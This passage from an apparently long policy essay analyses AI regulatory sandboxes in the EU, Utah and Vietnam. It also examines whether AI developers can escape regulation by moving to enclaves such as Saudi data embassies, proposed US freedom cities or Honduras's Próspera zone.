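The EU AI Act does more than Utah does to connect sandboxes with ordinary regulation. When a company finishes its time in a sandbox, the authority running it writes an exit report on what the company did and what the authority learned. The company can show this report to a certifier or market surveillance authority, which must take it into account when assessing the product. The 2026 amendment gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to open their AI sandboxes.

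The authority can publish an individual exit report only if the company agrees, so companies with bad results can keep them private. National authorities must also write annual reports on their sandboxes, covering incidents and lessons, and publish at least a summary. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens one at the deadline need not report until August 2028, eight months after the duties for recruitment software and other listed high-risk uses begin. Such late reports can't shape how those duties start, though they could still help to correct them.

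Vietnam's AI law also provides for controlled trials, and a decree with detailed rules took effect on 1 May 2026. Depending on the case, a province, a ministry or the Ministry of Public Security approves the trial. Vietnam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) explains that the trial certificate sets the trial's area, duration and size, which rules the authority relaxes, and when it may stop the trial. Completing a trial does not entitle a company to put its system into general use.

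The Vietnamese certificate also sets out what the company must report to the authorities, but reporting to officials does not inform the public. The choice of approving bodies could also cause a problem. If one province tests a medical chatbot and another tests a similar one with different measures, the results may be impossible to combine.

Liability rules also differ. Companies in an EU sandbox still have to pay for damage they cause, and Utah leaves patients' right to sue intact. In Vietnam, the law on science and innovation governs civil, criminal and administrative liability during a trial, and it allows some exemptions. An exemption may attract companies that could not otherwise afford to take part. But people who can't expect compensation have less reason to report an injury, so the trial may appear safer than it was.

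| Trial | Results published by early December 2026 | Rules changed because of it | Who could extend the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, Utah | Safety update after about three months, agreement rates after five | The trial's own drug list and conditions; no known change to general prescribing law | State legislature, or the licensing agency for its own rules |
| Nolla Health, Utah | None known from the trial itself | None known | The same bodies |
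| National sandboxes in the EU | Annual reports due a year after each sandbox opens | None known | The Commission for the list of high-risk uses; Parliament and the member states for the Act itself |
| Controlled trials in Vietnam | None known | None known | The Prime Minister for the high-risk list, ministries for technical details |

Vietnam could act on its results most quickly, because it can change its high-risk list without a new statute. Before setting its loan threshold for automated credit scoring, the State Bank could ask several banks to have officers re-examine a random sample of automated rejections at every loan size. If the software made most of its mistakes on small loans, a high threshold would exclude the applicants who most needed protection.

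## Enclaves as havens: which AI duties a developer can escape by moving

A company can try to avoid a country's AI rules by moving somewhere with fewer of them. Whether this works depends on what triggers each duty. If Spain's duties applied to everyone who sold software to Spanish employers, a company that moved from Madrid to Dubai would still have to meet them when it sold to those employers. The move might free it from those duties if they applied only to companies established in Spain.

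### What a duty can attach to

| A duty can attach to | Example | What moving achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The market served | The AI Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems | Nothing, unless the company gives up its European customers |
| The company's place of establishment | The GDPR, which covers a company established in the EU even when it handles data about people elsewhere | The duty ends if the company closes its EU offices and neither offers services to people in the EU nor monitors them |
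| The place of training or computing | Copyright law on copying works to train a model; EU energy reporting for larger data centres | Moving the computing is enough, and the company can stay where it is |
| The hardware | US export controls on advanced chips | Nothing, because the controls still apply after the chips leave the United States |

The EU AI Act's duties depend mostly on the market a company serves. Article 2 covers any provider that sells an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, whether its offices are in Paris or Singapore. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in the EU. A company therefore can't avoid the Act by running its software on a server abroad and sending only the results to Europe.

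It is unclear whether this output rule depends on intent. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) points out that the Act's introductory recitals refer to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article has only "used". Suppose a software company in Lima ranks candidates for a Peruvian mining group, which later passes the ranking to its Madrid office. The article covers the software company, but the company could cite the recital to argue that it never intended any European use. Only the article is binding, though a court may consult the recital to interpret it.

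The output rule also mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. If an American developer kept its model off the EU market and the Lima company built its software on that model, the Lima company would have duties under the Act, but the American developer probably would not.

European companies that only export generally do not need to move to an enclave to escape the AI Act's provider duties. A company in Lyon that sells only to customers outside the EU, for example, is generally exempt from these duties because it puts nothing on the EU market. Amnesty International criticised EU lawmakers in 2024 for failing to ban the export of harmful AI systems.

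Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign AI company without a Korean office may have to appoint a representative there if it meets any one of three thresholds, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in that year;
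- an average of one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.

Registering in a free zone changes none of these figures. A large company might still ignore the duty, because Korea's fines are so small.

### What a new address still changes

Moving can affect a developer's copyright duties because copyright law is territorial. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the judge rejected its argument that the finished model was an infringing copy. The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent this kind of escape. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a recital extends this to models trained elsewhere, though lawyers disagree about whether a recital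 can have that effect.

Data protection law often covers foreign companies, but authorities may be unable to collect their fines. Clearview AI, a New York company, built a face recognition database from online photos, including photos of Europeans. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024 and said that earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct. Clearview had no European office, and its customers were mainly American police forces. It had not moved to avoid the GDPR, but its case shows what a company could gain by keeping its staff, assets and customers out of Europe. A company with European customers would have more to lose, because authorities could act against its sales.

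An injured person in the EU can sue a foreign manufacturer or its importer under European law. If there is no importer and the manufacturer's only assets are in an enclave, she may win a judgment but depend on the enclave's courts to enforce it.

Developers can avoid more duties by moving tests on people. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to try a medical chatbot on patients could avoid the EU's conditions for real-world tests by running the trial in a zone outside Europe. It would then have difficulty using the results, because the Act requires data for high-risk systems to reflect the place and setting where people will use them. A trial on a Caribbean island would provide little evidence about patients in a German hospital.

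Moving also makes inspection harder. The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model remotely, but its officials can't enter a building in Riyadh or Dubai without the host state's permission. The Commission can still fine the provider or restrict the model's sale in Europe, so its power depends on how much the provider earns there.

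The largest gap allows developers of advanced models to work in secret. The AI Act imposes no duties on a developer that trains a model outside the EU, uses it only in its own offices there and sends no output to Europe. That developer could keep a dangerous model or a serious accident secret from European regulators as long as it did not sell the model. An enclave would add to this secrecy only if the host state's ordinary law required developers to report such things and the enclave did not.

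### When moving pays

A company considering a move can compare its savings with three costs. It should move for the sake of lighter rules if

S > M + L + p × R

where S is the saving in compliance costs, M the cost of moving, L the profit lost through poorer market access, p the probability that the host state reverses the zone's rules, and R the loss if that happens.

Suppose two companies in Lyon make software for sorting job applications. One sells to employers in the EU. The other, the exporter, trains its model in Lyon but sells only to employers in the Gulf and Latin America, who run the software themselves. Both are considering moving to a zone and staying there for at least five years. All the numbers below are invented.

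| Over five years, in millions of euros | European seller | Exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in compliance costs (S) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Cost of moving (M) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Profit lost through poorer market access (L) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss from reversal (20% × 3.0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Net result | −2.1 | +1.1 |

The European seller would save little by moving because most of its duties come from having European customers. It would also lose business if some employers preferred a supplier closer to them. The exporter already has no provider duties under the AI Act, but leaving Lyon would free it from the GDPR's rules on the CVs it uses for training. It would gain from moving unless the chance of a reversal exceeded 57%.

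The result changes if the exporter builds a data centre in the zone, because it can relocate its staff but not the building or its power connection. If a reversal would then cost €15 million, the expected loss rises to €3 million and moving leaves the exporter €1.3 million worse off. It should move only if it thinks the chance of a reversal is below about 11%. Heavy investment therefore makes a company more dependent on the host state keeping its promises.

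The formula leaves out taxes, electricity, capital and chips, any of which can justify a move by itself. One way to test a claim that lax AI rules attracted a company is therefore to set S to zero. If the move would still pay, lighter rules are not needed to explain it.

### Lenient regulators and strict ones

Banks have had much longer than AI companies to choose between regulators. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), the economists Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma found that banks transferred funds to countries with fewer banking regulations. The relationship was much stronger where the receiving country was a developed one with strong protections for property and creditors.

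Companies may also benefit from submitting to strict law. Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz (2004) studied foreign companies that had listed their shares in the United States, which usually subjected them to stricter disclosure rules and more lawsuits. At the end of 1997, the ratio of market value to asset value was 16.5% higher for these companies than for others from the same countries. Better companies may have been more likely to list in the United States, so the law may not have caused the whole difference. Still, many companies accepted strict rules in return for cheaper capital and more trust from investors.

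The crypto exchange Binance left China soon after its founding in 2017, moved between several countries and for years said that it had no headquarters. This did not protect it from American law, because it had American customers. In 2023 it pleaded guilty to violating US anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. In December 2025 it obtained licences from the regulator of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone.

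That choice fits what the lawyer Basu Majumdar (2026) describes in *Are the UK and Europe Losing their Crypto Asset Crowns?* as growing "jurisdiction shopping" by crypto companies. He thinks Dubai and Abu Dhabi attract them with clear rules, familiar law and quick decisions. The DIFC's regulator aims to finish reviewing an application within four months, while the British regulator can take six months over a complete application and twelve over an incomplete one.

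The rules are not particularly light. A company that holds crypto assets for customers in Abu Dhabi's zone must check its holdings against its records every week and get an outside verification every year. No single person may control the digital keys to the assets. The company also needs more capital than other crypto businesses there. Basu Majumdar finds these rules close in substance to those that Britain has proposed. He advises companies on licences and gives no figures on how many have moved, so his article is better evidence about the rules than about their effect.

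Finance is an imperfect guide to AI, since a bank can transfer money abroad much more easily than a developer can move engineers and a data centre. But both industries have customers who care whether a supplier is trustworthy. A hospital may prefer an AI company whose regulator is respected, even if it charges more.

### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

In April 2025 a Saudi regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil where foreign law protects the data, as Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains. An earlier example is Estonia, which has kept copies of important government records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement so that the state could keep functioning after a cyberattack or an invasion.

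The draft Saudi law describes three types of hub. A foreign government alone would operate a private hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In an extended hub, a company would work under an agreement with that government. A virtual hub would be open to ordinary commercial customers, whose data would come under the law of an approved foreign state.

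A data embassy would usually be a poor haven because it keeps the guest country's law in place. If a German ministry stored pension records in a private hub in Riyadh, German law would still govern them. A virtual hub could be a better haven if Saudi Arabia approved states with weak data law and customers could choose among them. But that choice would apply only to the data, so a company using the hub to score job applicants in Spain would still have duties under the AI Act. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* also questions how practical it would be to keep the home country's jurisdiction.

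According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, which did not propose a framework for regulating AI despite its title. The country has no AI-specific law, but it has continued to issue AI policies. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists a responsible AI policy and a national risk-management framework among the 2026 policies.

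The law did not exist, so it can't have drawn companies to Saudi Arabia. xAI announced in November 2025 that it would develop a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Humain had access to land, electricity and a great deal of state capital. That month, the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

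The arrangement therefore attached some of the most important duties to the hardware. EnterpriseAM relayed a Bloomberg report that data embassies could give the United States control over computing power in Saudi Arabia and help keep the technology from China. A developer that moved to Saudi Arabia for the chips might face American supervision of its computing that is stricter than anything in Saudi AI policy.

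### Freedom cities in the United States

While campaigning in 2023, Donald Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. WIRED reported in March 2025 that advocates, including people connected with the Honduran zone Próspera, were lobbying for cities with exemptions from federal regulation. No such city exists for an AI company to move to, and Congress is not known to have passed a law to create one.

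A freedom city could in theory weaken state AI laws. The federal government has exclusive jurisdiction over some federal land, and state laws passed after it acquired that jurisdiction generally don't apply there unless Congress allows them. But a developer in such a city that sold a loan-scoring model to a bank in Denver would still be doing business in Colorado, and the bank would still have to explain rejections under Colorado's new law. Congress could override state AI laws more effectively with a national statute, without requiring anyone to move.

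Federal land may be more valuable to AI companies as a place to build than as a way to escape AI duties. In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres and power plants. Companies there would gain land, electricity and possibly faster permits, but the sites were not meant to be exempt from AI law.

### Próspera and the promise that lasted a year

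Unlike these proposals, Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, already operates as a zone with its own rules. Companies in its regulated industries can choose the rules of one of several dozen countries or propose their own. Its history shows that a host state can reverse its policy on a zone more than once.

Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which strongly opposes the zones, traces them to a 2011 constitutional reform inspired by the economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court struck down the first version in October 2012. That December, Congress removed four judges who had ruled against it, and in January 2013 it changed the constitution again to permit employment and economic development zones (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). The court, with new judges, upheld this version in 2014.

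Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) describes much of what followed in detail, but it is the pleading of the companies that built Próspera and favours them. In March 2021 they signed an agreement that guaranteed the zone's legal framework until at least January 2064. The zone's technical secretary signed for Honduras, although his office ran the zone. The main company could choose a set amount of compensation instead of proving its losses, and an amendment on 18 November 2021 raised that amount from $45 million to $150 million, growing by 10% a year. Ten days later, Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, who had promised to abolish the zones.

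In April 2022, thirteen months after the original agreement, Congress repealed the zone law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but the required second vote never took place. In September 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the framework had been unconstitutional from the beginning. Honduras Próspera argues that the government had packed the court and that Honduran law did not allow a retroactive ruling. Opponents can reply that the zones survived because judges were removed in 2012.

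Próspera stayed open after the repeal and the ruling, and reported more than 300 active legal entities in July 2025. But the authorities made it harder to do business there. Honduras Próspera says that customs restrictions stopped a factory from importing some of its materials and from selling abroad, and that police and municipal officials chained the gates of a building in October 2024 over unpaid local taxes. Landowners also faced uncertainty because their titles had moved from the national property register to the zone's own.

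The present government is friendlier, but the law remains unsettled. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the zones in September as legally void, although in July the economic development minister had signed an agreement recognising Próspera as a go-between with international investors. *Próspera* (Pineda, 2026), an editorial from the Honduran station Radio Progreso, asks how the government can legitimise an unconstitutional zone. It also objects that the plans, which include data centres, affect land of the Garífuna people, who had not been consulted beforehand. In September the state's lawyers filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, which responded by proposing talks (*Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, El Heraldo, 2026).

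### Who came to Próspera

There is little sign that AI companies have moved to Próspera for its rules. Próspera (2026) promoted Honduras as a destination for "new AI-driven technologies" after its chief executive spoke at a summit in El Salvador, but its account of the event names no developer that relocated. Tercera Información reports that Silicon Valley funds led by figures such as Peter Thiel and Sam Altman have backed the zone, but an investment by someone who runs an AI company does not mean that the company will move there.

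Biotechnology has been more successful. The start-up Minicircle has offered an experimental gene therapy in Próspera that American regulators have not approved. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reports that Próspera has a life sciences partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA. A patient can fly to Roatán, receive an injection under the zone's rules and go home. But an AI company's customers usually stay in their own countries, so those countries' rules still apply.

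Factors other than AI rules also affect where companies build data centres. Diarra (2026) reports in *Honduras in Washington's Sights* that the US official Thomas Hardy called reform of the Honduran energy sector the key to American investment in AI and data centres. If he is right, unreliable electricity is a bigger obstacle than AI regulation, and an exemption from AI rules would not remove it.

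### What the reversal may cost

In 2022, the companies behind Próspera began arbitration against Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, seeking almost $10.8 billion. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still used that figure in April, but the claimants had reduced their demand by then. In their October 2025 pleading, they ask Honduras to restore their rights or pay $1.63 billion, as well as $1 million for moral harm and interest. The $1.63 billion is still around 4% of the country's annual economic output and almost ten times the $166 million the project had raised.

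Their experts valued the business that would have existed without the reversal at $1.69 billion and subtracted $63.7 million for what the claimants still own. To allow for the chance that the business would have failed anyway, they used the survival rates of American management and real-estate companies, which averaged 69.8% after five years. They justified the comparison by treating Próspera as highly stable, like the United States. That assumption is generous for a Honduran zone, even though the claimants argue that Honduras had promised such stability. The experts also had no close comparison for a business that sells government services.

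The arbitrators have not yet decided the merits of the case against Honduras. Honduras argues, among other things, that Próspera was never lawfully established and that essential security interests protect the state's decisions. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the arbitrators refused to consider these objections separately because they overlapped with the rest of the case.

Honduras has already faced other consequences. The investor behind another zone, Morazán, has brought a claim that could exceed $100 million. In 2025 the US State Department reported that foreign investors in general were reluctant to expand, partly because of the Supreme Court's ruling. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but this did not end the case. It returned by ratifying the convention again on 17 July 2026, according to ICSID (2026), the same day its minister signed the agreement with Próspera.

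An award would go to the companies that brought the claim, and the businesses that rented offices from them would not automatically receive a share. Próspera warns newcomers of legal instability, political violence and expropriation, and its disclaimer requires them to accept the legal risks and give up claims over them against the zone's promoters (Próspera, 2025). An AI company there would therefore have to bear the loss from another reversal or, if an investment treaty allowed it, bring its own claim against Honduras.

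Host states can make a zone more attractive by promising to compensate investors if the rules change, but this makes the rules more expensive to change. Honduras guaranteed Próspera's framework for more than 40 years, far longer than anyone can foresee the risks of AI. If a government gave an AI enclave the same guarantee and later found that its developers needed stricter supervision, it might have to pay the developers before it could supervise them more strictly.
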